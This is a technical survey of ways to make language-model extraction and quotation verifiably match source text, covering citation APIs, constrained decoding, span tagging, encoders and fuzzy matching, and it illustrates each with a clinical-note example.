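A model can return a sentence number with each answer it extracts from a note, such as "drug: metoprolol, sentence 2". Software then looks up sentence 2 in its stored copy of the note and displays it next to the answer. The model doesn't write the quotation, so it cannot alter the wording. If the model returns a number that matches no sentence in the note, the lookup fails and the software can reject the answer.

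*A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* describes sentence numbers as a typical way to select whole sentences, but as unsuitable for spans of arbitrary length. Sentence 2 contains a drug, a dose, a frequency and a diagnosis, and its number doesn't show which words are the dose. The model also still writes the value itself, "metoprolol". It could answer "drug: warfarin, sentence 2", and the software would display a genuine sentence next to an invented drug.

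Invetech's *Deterministic Quoting* applies the same idea to question answering. Invetech designs medical devices, and its engineers wanted an assistant that could quote technical and medical documents without altering them. Their system works as follows:

1. A program divides the documents into chunks, preferably of about a paragraph, and gives each one a unique reference string, such as the document's title and section number.
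2. A search step selects the chunks that seem relevant to the user's question and passes them to the model with their reference strings.
3. The model writes an answer that includes quotations, each starting with a reference string.
4. Software discards the text of every quotation and keeps only the reference string.
5. If the string is in the index, the software inserts the stored chunk. If not, the model invented the reference, and the quotation is invalid.

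The user sees the inserted text on a blue background and the model's own words on white. The software ensures that everything on blue is verbatim, so Invetech's count of zero hallucinations there confirms that the software works but does not measure the model's reliability. The engineers state that the model can still choose an irrelevant passage and that the text on white can still be wrong.

Invetech also compared a standard system built on GPT-4 with one that used deterministic quoting, on 60 cases from a private dataset. Hallucinations in the model's own words fell from 12% to 2%, and the share of questions answered rose from 83% to 88%. The share of relevant quotations rose from 90% to 92%, a difference of about one case. Invetech calls the results preliminary and concludes only that the method does not seem to make answers worse.

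### Anthropic's Citations feature

In January 2025 Anthropic added a similar mechanism to its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its Claude models. In *Anthropic's new Citations API*, Willison (2025) connected the mechanism with deterministic quoting and welcomed it because developers had found such systems hard to build.

According to the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* documentation, the service splits plain text and PDF files into sentences. Developers can also supply their own chunks, which suits lists and transcripts. Claude writes its answer with citations in an internal format, and software converts each citation into a location and the text stored there. The location is a range of characters for plain text, pages for a PDF, and chunks for material the developer divided. Anthropic does not charge for the quoted text as output, because the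 model doesn't generate it.

The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* guarantees that citations contain "valid pointers to the provided documents". A citation therefore cannot refer to a nonexistent sentence, and its quotation cannot differ from the stored text. For a PDF, the stored text is what software extracted from the file, so an extraction error would presumably appear in the quotation too. Scans without extractable text cannot be cited.

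The guarantee does not cover which sentence the model cites or how it words its answer. Willison asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about trends in a blog post, and its answer included a valid pointer and an exact quotation. The quoted passage reported that 18 organisations had models ranking above the original GPT-4 on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Claude's own sentence kept the number but left out the leaderboard, which turned a result from one ranking into a general statement.

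For extraction, Anthropic recommends asking for one line per field, such as "grass_color: green", with a citation for each. The developer's code must check that every field has a value and at least one citation, because the API guarantees neither. Prompts that ask only for JSON, a common format for structured data, may produce few or no citations. In the May version, the API rejected requests that combined citations with Structured Outputs, the setting that forces an answer into a fixed JSON structure.

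Tarun Amasa, chief executive of the financial software company Endex, said that the feature had reduced "source hallucinations and formatting issues from 10% to 0%" (Anthropic, 2025). The announcement doesn't include the number of answers tested or the test method, and the figure combines two kinds of error. A fall to zero is plausible if Endex was counting references to passages that don't exist, because the design rules those out, but it would not show that the cited sentences were the right ones. Anthropic also claimed, based on internal tests, that the feature improves "recall accuracy" by up to 15% over most custom systems.

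### How large the numbered pieces should be

A single cited sentence is easy to check, but it may not contain enough to establish the answer. In an example from *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model supported an answer about Alberic III by citing the sentence that names him, but the relationship in question appeared in the sentences that followed.

Researchers gave four open models long documents split into chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and asked 585 questions. Another model judged whether each cited chunk was relevant and whether the cited text as a whole supported the statement, and the researchers combined the two judgements into an F1 score. To keep the comparison fair, they compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. When Llama 3.3 70B cited four to seven sentences, its score was 0.51 with single-sentence chunks and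 0.69 with four-sentence chunks. In all 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text, the best chunk size was larger than the smallest available, and it was usually four or eight sentences. The correctness of the answers hardly changed with chunk size.

This is fairly good evidence that single sentences are too small for answers that draw on several of them. Wang and colleagues left statements that cited a single sentence out of their main analysis, so the finding may not apply to a dose or a date, which usually needs only one. A more basic problem with clinical notes is that software can split their sentences in the wrong place. A simple program that ends a sentence at every full stop followed by a space would cut the example after "b.i.d.", leaving "for AFib." as a separate sentence. A model that cited that fragment as the reason for the prescription would point to real text that doesn't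 mention the drug.

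## Can a system be built so that only source text can come out?

When a model cites numbered sentences, the quotations are exact because software supplies them. Software can also guarantee exact text while the model is writing by blocking every token that would depart from the source document. Unlike sentence numbers, this form of constrained decoding can pick out a single dose or name.

### How software blocks a token

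At each step, a model converts its logits, the scores of all possible next tokens, into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Before selecting a token, the software checks each one against a rule and sets the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity, a step called masking. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so a forbidden token cannot be selected. The other probabilities rise in proportion until they add up to 1.

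Suppose a model fills in a drug field from the invented note, and the rule permits only words that occur in the note. The probabilities below are made up, and each word counts as one token for simplicity.

| Next word | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| warfarin | 0.90 | 0 |
| metoprolol | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| stroke | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| All words outside the note, except warfarin | 0.02 | 0 |

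The mask makes "warfarin" impossible, but it doesn't make the model better at recognising drugs. If the software samples from these probabilities, one answer in four will be "stroke". Searching the note for each answer would have caught "warfarin", which isn't in the note, but it wouldn't catch "stroke", because that word is there.

### Why valid JSON can contain invented text

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer constrained decoding to control the format of an answer. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), the developer supplies a JSON schema listing the required fields and their types, and the provider turns it into rules about which tokens may come next. A schema can require a drug field containing text and a status field containing either "current" or "past". But once the model has opened the quotation marks of the drug field, it can write almost any text there, including "warfarin",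 whether or not that word appears in the source.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a source calls someone a "country music artist" and a model returns "American country music artist". The answer passes every schema check. Most of the 21 models tested followed the schema almost perfectly, but the best score for exactly correct values on 5,000 text records was 83.0%. The scoring also rejects synonyms and correct items in the wrong order, so the other 17% is not a rate of invention.

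Format rules can still repair some content. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks. Between 78.6% and 100% of each model's answers fitted the schema without constraints, and all did with constraints. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required numbers. Forcing them to write numbers raised their accuracy on that task from zero to 100%. But another model, asked to write an email, filled the body with "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." and still received the full score for structure.

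*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same limit when models had to call software functions. A schema did not improve the accuracy of Llama and Mistral models whose calls were already in the right format. With a schema, Qwen3-8B's share of validly formatted calls rose by 15.5 percentage points, but its share of correct calls rose by only 5.5 points.

A strict format can make extraction worse. *ExtractBench* attributes some of the declines it found to models losing the ability to skip a difficult field or leave it empty, as they can when working from a prompt alone. Semin and colleagues noticed that models without a forced format sometimes reasoned in writing before they answered, which could improve the answer.

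To control the content of a field, the software has to build a new rule for each document, because no context-free grammar, the type of rule set that many of these tools use, can require the second half of an arbitrary text to repeat the first. Štulc and Drchal (2026) point to this textbook result in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*.

### Early systems

De Cao, Izacard and colleagues (2020), in *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval*, built GENRE, a model that links a name in a text to its Wikipedia article by writing the article's title. They stored about six million titles in a trie, a tree in which titles that begin alike share a branch, and let the model write only continuations found in the trie. After "Leonardo", for instance, it might be able to write " da" or " Di" but not " the". In tests on six datasets, with a list of candidate titles for each name, GENRE's average F1 was 88.8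 with this constraint and 79.6 without it.

A second version of GENRE copied the whole input and inserted brackets around names. Outside a name, it could write only the next token of the input or an opening bracket. This approach is already close to the latest methods, but it required a model trained for the task.

GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter system from DeepMind, answered questions and backed each answer with a quotation (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*). A mask limited each quotation to tokens that continued a passage in the retrieved documents, but the answer itself was unconstrained. After brief training, the model quoted exactly about 75% of the time without the mask. The team also penalised inexact quotations during later training, because its masking software was an unfinished prototype.

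### LogitMatch

Semin and colleagues developed LogitMatch for models that return a JSON list of spans. It needs no training and switches between three modes:

1. In default mode, the model writes freely.
2. When the model opens the field that holds a span's text, the software enters select mode. The model must now choose a token that occurs somewhere in the input.
3. The software then enters copy mode. The model can either continue with the text that follows in the input or close the quotation marks, which returns the software to default mode.

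For the invented note, the model might choose "met" in select mode. In copy mode, it could then add "opro" and "lol", or stop early, but it could not write "metformin".

Tokens complicate this scheme. A model may split a word into different tokens when writing than when reading, so copy mode has to accept every token that matches the beginning of the remaining text. A token can also contain both a quotation mark and the first letters of a word, so the software has to apply two rules to it.

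LogitMatch extracted the French place name "Saint - Gaudens" with its odd spacing, which the unconstrained model had corrected. LogitMatch had a mixed effect on overall scores. The table compares F1 with and without LogitMatch when the model also gives an occurrence number for each span.

| Model | Names, free | Names, LogitMatch | Grammar, free | Grammar, LogitMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0 | 72.4 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
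| Mistral Small 24B | 78.3 | 75.2 | 18.6 | 24.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.6 | 79.1 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.2 | 89.8 | 38.6 | 45.1 |

Semin and colleagues say that the method improves results on both tasks, but for names this is true only with Gemma. The losses may occur partly because ordinary matching discards a span it cannot find, while LogitMatch makes the model return some text from the source instead. If that text is wrong, it counts as a false positive.

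LogitMatch doesn't record which occurrence of a repeated string the output refers to. In the pattern task, where repeats are common, Qwen3-8B scored 40.1 with LogitMatch alone and 68.6 when it also output occurrence numbers. Semin and colleagues could not run the method on GPT-5-mini because OpenAI does not expose its logits. They also tried to constrain tagging in the same way, but gave up because of problems with the tokens at the boundaries between text and tags.

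### Constrained tagging

Štulc and Drchal solved the boundary problem in October 2026. Their method has the model copy the whole input and wrap each span in tags. At each step, software allows only the next piece of the input or valid markup. The method works with existing models and needs only a prompt and a list of labels.

The software keeps a cursor in the source document to mark how far the model has copied. To find which tokens the model may produce next, it searches a trie of the model's entire vocabulary for those that match the text after the cursor. The trie is built from bytes because some tokens contain only part of a character such as "é" or "語".

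A finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a few defined states, controls when tags can appear. Outside a span, the model can copy text or open a tag. Inside a tag, it can write only a permitted label. Inside a span, it can copy more text or, if the span isn't empty, close it. The model can end its answer only after copying the whole input.

The table shows the steps for tagging the sentence "Started metoprolol 25 mg." with the labels DRUG and DOSE. The assumed tokens are "Started", " met", "opro", "lol", " 25", " mg" and ".". Each tag counts as one step, although a tag usually takes several tokens.

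| Step | Copied so far | Allowed next | Model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | "Started" or a shorter piece such as "Start"; opening tag | "Started" |
| 2 | Started | " met" or a shorter piece; opening tag | Opening tag |
| 3 | Started | DRUG; DOSE | DRUG |
| 4 | Started | "met" or a shorter piece | "met" |
| 5 | Started met | "opro" or a shorter piece; closing tag | "opro" |
| 6 | Started metopro | "lol" or a shorter piece; closing tag | "lol" |
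| 7 | Started metoprolol | " 25" or a shorter piece; closing tag | Closing tag |
| 8 | Started metoprolol | " 25" or a shorter piece; opening tag | Opening tag |
| 9 | Started metoprolol | DRUG; DOSE | DOSE |
| 10 | Started metoprolol | "25" or a shorter piece | "25" |
| 11 | Started metoprolol 25 | " mg" or a shorter piece; closing tag | " mg" |
| 12 | Started metoprolol 25 mg | "."; closing tag | Closing tag |
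| 13 | Started metoprolol 25 mg | "."; opening tag | "." |
| 14 | The whole sentence | End of answer | End of answer |

The result is `Started <SPAN><LABEL>DRUG</LABEL>metoprolol</SPAN> <SPAN><LABEL>DOSE</LABEL>25 mg</SPAN>.` The first span began after the cursor passed character 8 and ended after it passed character 18, so the drug is at characters 9–18. There is no need to search the source for the extracted text, and in the full note the cursor's position would also distinguish the dose "25" from the "25" in "2025".

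The model cannot write "warfarin" at any step. But it could have written DOSE at step 3, closed the first span after "metopro", or put a tag around "Started".

The shorter pieces let a span begin or end inside a word. In the data that Štulc and Drchal used, 22% of translation errors do so, typically at a wrong word ending. At steps 2 and 8, the opening tag includes the space before the word, because many models write a space and the character after it as one token.

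When the source contains the character "<", the software treats it as text and does not let a tag open there. Only 2 of roughly 19,200 reference spans began with that character, but this rule could matter more for laboratory results, where values such as "<0.5" are common.

A reasoning model writes text that isn't in the source before it answers, so the software applies the mask only after the marker that ends its reasoning. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) provides some evidence that this order does not reduce accuracy. In its tests, six Qwen models reasoned freely about a letter puzzle and then wrote the answer in JSON. Constraining the answer raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points, though for five of the models the gain was smaller than the reported margin of error.

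### How well the guarantee held

Štulc and Drchal tested six open models with 2 to 117 billion parameters: two Gemma 4 models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.8-27B, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They used six datasets, which covered names in English news, names in 12 languages, toxic passages in online comments, answers to legal questions, translation errors and grammatical errors. They ran each model three times with different random seeds.

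Constrained tagging was compared with two other methods. Unconstrained tagging used the same prompt without the mask. In context-based prompting, the model had to return a JSON list of spans, each with a label and usually four to eight surrounding words. A program then searched the source for those words.

Of 255,312 constrained generations, 56 (0.022%) failed to reproduce the input. In each, the model stopped during its reasoning or reached the 18,000-token limit before finishing, so none was a copying error. Software can easily detect both kinds of failure.

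Generations failed far more often on long inputs than on short ones. About 253,000 generations involved a single text, usually a short one, and ten of them failed. In the remaining 2,400 or so, the model had to copy 64 sentences joined into one input, and 46 failed, or about 2%. All 46 were on the multilingual names. Qwen3.8-27B, with a low level of reasoning, left 13.7% of those long inputs unfinished.

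Without the mask, an average of 34.6% of tagged outputs across the six datasets did not reproduce the input. With context-based prompting, the program could not find 8.5% of the returned spans on average, and 22.4% on the legal questions. Adding a JSON grammar did not help, and the average was then 9.2%. The search required an exact match of the surrounding words, so some of the missing spans may have been correct names next to a misquoted word. A more tolerant search would probably recover some of them.

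The 34.6% also depends on strict scoring, since Štulc and Drchal discarded an entire output if one character differed. Semin and colleagues instead repaired small deviations by searching for the nearest match. With Gemma 4 31B, their unconstrained tagging scored 88.9 on multilingual names and 52.9 on grammar, compared with 88.8 and 50.7 for constrained tagging. With Qwen3-8B, unconstrained tagging led by 3 points on names and 11 or 12 on grammar. The prompts differed, so this is not a clean comparison, but it suggests that unconstrained tagging followed by repair can be as accurate as constrained tagging.

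### Why context-based prompting was often more accurate

The table gives the average F1, with partial credit for overlapping characters, for three models that each ran at two levels of reasoning.

| Task | Constrained tagging | Unconstrained tagging | Context-based prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in English news | 70.4 | 57.1 | 77.1 |
| Names in 12 languages | 66.5 | 62.7 | 84.0 |
| Toxic passages | 16.9 | 24.2 | 27.9 |
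| Legal answers | 34.4 | 32.4 | 33.4 |
| Translation errors | 9.6 | 7.8 | 9.5 |
| Grammatical errors | 24.7 | 21.5 | 37.6 |

Context-based prompting scored 7 to 17 points higher than constrained tagging on four tasks, even though it was the only one of the two to lose spans. Štulc and Drchal ran no significance tests and do not treat differences of a point or two as established, so the other two tasks were practically ties.

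Their explanation is that the model, because it copies the whole text, has to decide at every possible span whether to open a tag. It opens tags too often. On the legal data, where half of the questions have no answer in the passage, constrained tagging returned 1.13 spans per question, compared with 0.61 for context-based prompting and 0.54 in the reference. Its spans there were also too long, averaging 138 characters compared with 63 in the reference. In English news, 12.8% of its spans had the right label but the wrong boundaries, compared with 3.7% for context-based prompting.

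Because of the same tendency, constrained tagging misses less. It completely missed 2.9% of the names in English news, while context-based prompting missed 6.1%. Štulc and Drchal therefore recommend constrained tagging for proposing spans that a person then accepts or rejects.

Their explanation is probably incomplete, because unconstrained tagging also copies the whole text. On multilingual names, Qwen3.8-27B with low reasoning scored 70.6 without the mask and 54.4 with it, using the same prompt, so the mask must have changed which spans the model marked. When the mask forbids the highest-scoring token, the model outputs the best permitted one, which may open a tag or extend a span that should have ended.

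The smallest model, Gemma 4 E2B, shows how this could happen. Without the mask, its outputs on the legal questions averaged 32 tokens, and 99% did not reproduce the passage, presumably because it wrote a short answer instead. With the mask, it had to copy the passage to the end, and it scored 11.2, compared with 38.6 with context-based prompting.

Stronger models did better with the constraint. Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning scored 41.8 on the legal questions with constrained tagging and 17.4 with context-based prompting. With medium reasoning, gpt-oss-20b did better with constrained tagging on four of the six datasets, including both name datasets. Gemma 4 31B, the best model overall, had no context-based run for comparison.

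Masking did not measurably slow generation, but copying the input took time. On the legal questions, models without reasoning wrote 3.6 times as many tokens when copying the input as they did with context-based prompting. On the learners' essays, which contain about 14 errors each, the tagged copy was shorter than a list of spans would have been.

### Small models that select words

Encoders such as the BERT labellers avoid copying errors altogether because they label the input instead of writing an answer. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to answer questions with text from more than 100,000 computational linguistics papers.

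The encoder is based on ModernBERT, has 150 million parameters, and takes a question and a section of a paper as input. It was cheap to train because a large model, Qwen 3.6 35B, did the labelling. Qwen marked the relevant passages in about 21,000 training examples, and the encoder learned to reproduce those labels.

Recski and colleagues tested the encoder on 20 questions with five sections each. Researchers on the team judged 47 of the 100 sections relevant and marked 78 passages in them. The scores compare the words each model selected with the words the researchers marked.

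| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL-Verbatim encoder | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
| GLM-5 | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 |
| Mistral Small, standard prompt | 40.4 | 56.0 | 46.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, prompt for whole paragraphs | 39.4 | 57.4 | 46.7 |
| Mistral Small, prompt for whole paragraphs | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.6 |

The encoder had a higher F1 than the Qwen model that labelled its training data, although the Qwen model is over 200 times larger. The encoder scored higher because it selected less text. It returned nothing for 60 of the 100 sections, while Mistral Small, asked for whole paragraphs, returned nothing for 35. Mistral Small would still be better for a user who wants every relevant passage, since it found 73% of the marked words and the encoder found 45%.

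The benchmark is too small to establish a lead of five points. Recski and colleagues also used the benchmark itself to compare probability thresholds for selecting a token, and reported the best one, 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, the encoder's F1 was 49.3, almost the same as GLM-5's. Recski and colleagues describe the relevance judgements as subjective, and they could not properly measure agreement between annotators.

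The software's settings would also need changing for ordinary information extraction. It discards any span shorter than ten characters, so it would drop "25 mg" and "AFib" but keep "metoprolol", which has exactly ten. It also merges spans up to 20 characters apart and includes the text between them.

### Using guaranteed text in practice

LogitMatch and constrained tagging need access to logits at every step, so they suit open models that a developer runs directly. With a closed model that returns only text, a developer can number the source sentences or search the source for the returned text afterwards. An encoder can run on an ordinary computer, but it usually needs training examples for each new task.

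A system that can return only source text cannot turn "3 Oct 2025" into 2025-10-03 or "b.i.d." into "twice daily". A separate program can convert the returned span to the standard form, and the user can then check the result against the wording in the note.

As with Anthropic's Citations, how exactly the output matches the source also depends on the text the software received. Štulc and Drchal convert their inputs to a standard Unicode form, in which an accented letter always has the same encoding. Recski and colleagues extract text from PDF files, and their conversion replaces some formulas with placeholders.

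The most serious remaining errors are real spans with the wrong label. When the models correctly marked the boundaries of an organisation's name in English news under constrained tagging, they labelled it a location 31.7% of the time.

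## How is returned text matched to the source afterwards?

Source matching begins after the model has answered, so it works with any model, open or closed. Software takes each returned string and looks for it in the source document, usually in this order:

1. Search for the string exactly as the model wrote it.
2. If that fails, convert the string and the source to a common form, with the same Unicode encoding, letter case, spacing, hyphens and quotation marks. Search again, and translate any match back into positions in the original source.
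3. If that fails too, run a fuzzy search, which finds the most similar passage and checks its similarity against a threshold.
4. Accept the match, repair the returned text from the source, ask the model again, or reject the item.

Each search allows more difference than the one before, so it also accepts more wrong matches. With a capable model, the first two searches find most of the text. To build *PaliBench* (2026), a benchmark for translating classical Buddhist texts, researchers used GPT-5-mini to extract passages from existing translations by Bodhi and Thanissaro. About 95% of the non-empty passages from each translator matched the source verbatim or after small changes to characters, spacing and list numbers. Most of the rest matched once the software allowed for text that the translators had shortened with ellipses or replaced with a reference to another discourse. About 80 passages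 (0.2%) matched nothing, and the benchmark excludes them.

*PersianAnonymizer* (2026) used a language model to label personal information in Persian messages. Fuzzy search at a threshold of 0.6 recovered fewer than 5% of the labelled phrases, and about 1% still had no match, mostly stray English or Chinese fragments. These figures count the phrases that the software located, whether or not the matches were correct.

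### Differences in form

If a search ignores spacing, the software has to record where each character it compares was in the source. For example, Llama 3.3 returned "Saint-Gaudens" for a place that the source spells "Saint - Gaudens". If the software lower-cases both and removes the spaces around hyphens, both become "saint-gaudens". The software stores the original position of each of the 13 characters in the source's version. The first "s" came from position 1, the hyphen from position 7 and the last "s" from position 15. The match therefore covers characters 1–15 of the source, and the software can display the name as the source spells it.

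Character positions in the source do not always correspond one to one with positions in the common form used for matching. Unicode can store "é" as one character or as "e" followed by a separate accent, and a scanned page may contain "ﬁ" as a single character that the common form splits into "f" and "i".

Converting text to a common form can also erase differences that matter. The Unicode form that splits "ﬁ" also turns "10²" into "102", and lower-casing makes Mg, the symbol for magnesium, identical to mg for milligrams. Hugging Face's *interface utils*, published code for locating quotations in a document, compares only unaccented letters and digits. This avoids most punctuation problems, but it reduces both "<0.5" and ">0.5" to "0" and "5", so a laboratory result would match its opposite.

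### Measuring similarity

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Turning "metoprlol" into "metoprolol" takes one insertion, so the distance is 1. Software calculates it step by step. If d(i, j) is the distance between the first i characters of one string and the first j characters of the other, then

d(i, j) = min[ d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c ]

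where c is 0 if the two latest characters are the same and 1 if they differ. The starting values are d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j. A common way to turn the distance into a similarity is to divide it by the length of the longer string and subtract the result from 1. For the misspelled drug, this gives 1 − 1/10 = 0.90.

Some tools use the opposite scale. In Fuse.js, a search library for websites, 0 is a perfect match and 1 is a complete mismatch. Fuse.js' *How Fuzzy Search Works* gives "javscript" a score of 0.10 against "JavaScript". By default, the library keeps every result that scores 0.6 or less, which is much looser than the 0.6 threshold in *PersianAnonymizer*, where a phrase had to be at least 60% similar.

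The longest common subsequence is the longest series of items that two sequences share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its length L follows a similar rule:

L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1 if the latest items are the same, otherwise max[ L(i−1, j), L(i, j−1) ]

The items are often words. "metoprolol 75 mg" and "metoprolol 25 mg" share the subsequence "metoprolol mg", which has two words.

*OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses how new a scientific paper's ideas are, checks its model's quotations with a related method from Python's standard library. The method finds the longest unbroken run of shared words, then looks for further runs on either side of it. The similarity is 2M/T, where M is the number of matching words and T is the total number of words in both texts. For the two doses, it is 2 × 2 / 6 = 0.67. The quotation has to be compared with a passage of about the same length,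 because even a perfect 20-word quotation would score only 0.008 against a 5,000-word document.

Smith–Waterman alignment, which biologists use to find related stretches in long genetic sequences, avoids that problem by looking for the best-matching part of each text. It adds points for matches and subtracts them for mismatches and gaps:

H(i, j) = max[ 0, H(i−1, j−1) + s, H(i−1, j) − g, H(i, j−1) − g ]

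Here s is the score for comparing the two latest items and g is the penalty for skipping one. H is 0 along the edges. The 0 inside the brackets lets an alignment start anywhere without a penalty for the text before it. The table compares "metoprolol 75 mg" word by word with part of the invented note. A match scores 2, a mismatch scores −1, and g is 1.

| | Started | metoprolol | 25 | mg | b.i.d. |
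|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| metoprolol | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| mg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The highest score, 3, is where "mg" meets "mg". Tracing the diagonal back to the first match gives the passage "metoprolol 25 mg". Three matching words would have scored 6. In SafePassage, Barrow and colleagues also align quotations with the source before checking whether the passage supports the value.

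### What a threshold misses

All of these methods measure how similar two texts look. The next table shows scores from two of them for pairs of returned and source text. The character score comes from edit distance after lower-casing, and the word score is 2M/T.

| Returned | In the source | Characters | Words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| metoprolol 25mg | metoprolol 25 mg | 0.94 | 0.40 | Missing space |
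| metoprolol 75 mg | metoprolol 25 mg | 0.94 | 0.67 | Wrong dose |
| no history of diabetes | history of diabetes | 0.86 | 0.86 | Opposite meaning |
| prednisone | prednisolone | 0.83 | 0 | Another drug |
| atrial fibrillation | AFib | 0.21 | 0 | Same meaning |
| twice daily | b.i.d. | 0.18 | 0 | Same meaning |

The wrong dose differs from the right one by one character in 16, so it passes even a threshold of 0.9, while the faithful "atrial fibrillation" fails. A character threshold low enough to accept "atrial fibrillation" would also accept the wrong dose, the reversed history and the wrong drug. The missing space and the wrong dose have the same character score, so no threshold can accept one and reject the other. Comparing words is worse in this case, because the wrong dose scores higher than the missing space.

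Such errors are harder to detect in longer quotations. One wrong digit in a 200-character quotation leaves a similarity of 0.995. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* allows an edit distance of up to 15% of the returned text's length, counted in tokens, with a maximum of ten tokens. Text of six tokens or fewer therefore has to match exactly, apart from letter case. Once the text reaches seven tokens, one token may differ, which could be a changed dose or an added "no". In the paper's tests, larger distances brought little or no benefit and made the search much slower.

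Whether a loose match is a mistake depends on what the match is for. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses fuzzy matching to link sentences in generated biographies to the prompt sentences they came from. It tolerates small errors such as "1953" for "1954", because the wrong year still points to the right sentence. An extraction system that accepted the same match would put a wrong year in its table.

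Fuzzy matching is therefore reasonable for running text, but numbers, negations and names need stricter rules:

- **Numbers:** After finding a passage, software can list the numbers and units in both texts and require the same values in the same order. It can treat "1,250" and "1250" as equal, but not "2.5" and "25".
- **Negations:** Both texts should contain the same negating words, such as "no", "denies" and "without". The software should also look at the words just before the passage, because an exact match can leave out a preceding "no".
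- **Names:** Differences in case, accents and spacing are usually harmless, but a changed letter can turn one drug or person into another.

These rules will reject some correct answers, such as "two tablets" where the source has "2 tablets". A list of known equivalents can recover them and also link "AFib" to "atrial fibrillation", without lowering the threshold for other text.

### How LangExtract aligns text

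LangExtract, an open-source Python library from Google, extracts items with a language model and matches them to the source text. According to Google's documentation, an item that the library cannot locate has no character interval, and Google recommends filtering such items out. Goel and Kiraly (2025), in *Introducing LangExtract*, nevertheless describe the library as mapping every extracted item to its exact character positions in the source.

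The library splits a long document into chunks and sends them to the model in parallel. Goel and Kiraly say it does this because models can miss facts when they have to find several in a very long text. With Google's sample settings for *Romeo and Juliet*, each chunk has at most 1,000 characters, and the library makes three passes over the text to find more items. The play has 147,843 characters, so this takes at least 148 chunks and 444 model calls.

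LangExtract's *Alignment and Spans* describes the matching rules for a port of Google's library to the Elixir programming language. The port mirrors version 1.6.0 of the library, and the statuses and default values here are the port's. The examples apply the port's rules to the invented note.

| Status | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The words occur in an unbroken run, ignoring case | "metoprolol 25 mg" |
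| Lesser | Only the opening words occur | "metoprolol 75 mg", matched to "metoprolol" |
| Fuzzy | A passage is similar enough | "Prescribed metoprolol 25 mg", matched to "metoprolol 25 mg" |
| Not found | No passage meets the thresholds | "warfarin" |

For a fuzzy match, the longest common subsequence must cover at least 75% of the returned words, and the matching words must make up at least a third of the source passage. The second condition stops the software from collecting matching words scattered across a page. "Prescribed metoprolol 25 mg" just passes, because three of its four words are in the note.

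The wrong dose gets the status "lesser" because the software tries partial matches before fuzzy ones. A reader would see "metoprolol" highlighted in the note next to the extracted text "metoprolol 75 mg". The status shows that the two texts differ, but a program that only checks whether an item has a position would keep the wrong dose.

If a developer switches off partial matches, "metoprolol 75 mg" is not found, because its coverage is only 2/3. But "Started metoprolol 75 mg" still passes as a fuzzy match despite the wrong dose, because the extra correct word raises the coverage to 3/4. An added negation can also pass. If the source contains "history of diabetes" but not the word "no", the returned text "no history of diabetes" has a coverage of 3/4 as well. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would reject both, but a ten-word quotation with a wrong dose would still pass.

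The matching covers only the extracted text. The model can also attach a category and attributes to each item, such as a person's emotional state or the drug that a dose belongs to. The port's guide calls attributes "untrusted" because the software never compares them with the source. In the running example, the model could return "stroke" with the attribute "person: patient". The word is in the note, so its status would be "exact", even though it was the mother who had the stroke. Google presents the ability to add information from outside the source as a feature. Its documentation suggests that a developer could ask for "Capulet family daughter" as Juliet's identity, which the model would supply from its knowledge of the play.

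Google also recommends filtering out items that can't be located in the source, because models sometimes return text from the examples in the prompt. This filter misses such text if the document contains the same words. For example, Google's sample prompt includes a line spoken by ROMEO, and its test sentence also mentions Romeo. A search that ignores case would find the name in the sentence even if the model had taken it from the prompt.

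A matched position is useful only if the software that uses it counts in the same units. Google's version counts characters, while the port counts bytes, the units in which a computer stores text. Because "é" takes two bytes, the words "au lait" in "café au lait" begin at character 5 but byte 6, counting from 0. A program that treats the byte position as a character position returns "u lait".

The results can also change between library versions. Version 1.3.0 of Google's LangExtract replaced its fuzzy matching method with one based on the longest common subsequence, mainly for speed, according to release notes reposted in NewReleases' *github google/langextract v1.3.0*. Any published share of unmatched items should therefore include the library version as well as the threshold.

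### Repeated strings

Suppose a note reads "Metoprolol 25 mg. Losartan 25 mg." and the model returns these items: metoprolol, 25 mg, losartan, 25 mg. A search that always takes the first occurrence matches both doses to the "25 mg" after metoprolol.

By default, LangExtract's port avoids this by matching the whole list at once. It chooses the set of non-overlapping positions that covers the most words while following the order of the model's answer. The first "25 mg" then goes to metoprolol and the second to losartan. LangExtract's *Changelog* (2026) also lists an option for first-occurrence matching.

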